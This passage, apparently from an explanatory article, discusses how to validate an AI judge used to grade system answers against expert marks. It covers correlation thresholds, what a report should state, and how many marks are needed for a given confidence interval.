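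Arawjo recommends at least 30 random expert marks per system, none used to tune the judge. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using, and 0.4 is a sensible minimum. The report should state the judge's exact version and prompt, how the developer chose the marked answers, the answer-level correlation, the correction method and the effective number of marks. Fiedler would add the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals.

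Thirty marks are enough to use the method but not to get a precise result. For a system that is 75 per cent accurate and a judge with an answer-level correlation of 0.7, the 95 per cent interval would be about 11 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 410 marks per system, compared with 800 without the judge. These figures are based on independent answers and correct expert marks, so they are too optimistic if many questions come from the same paper or the experts make mistakes.

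Most of these methods also assume that the developer doesn't use early results to decide what experts mark next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) drops this assumption for rankings based on pairwise comparisons, so a developer can use earlier human preferences to choose which models people compare next.
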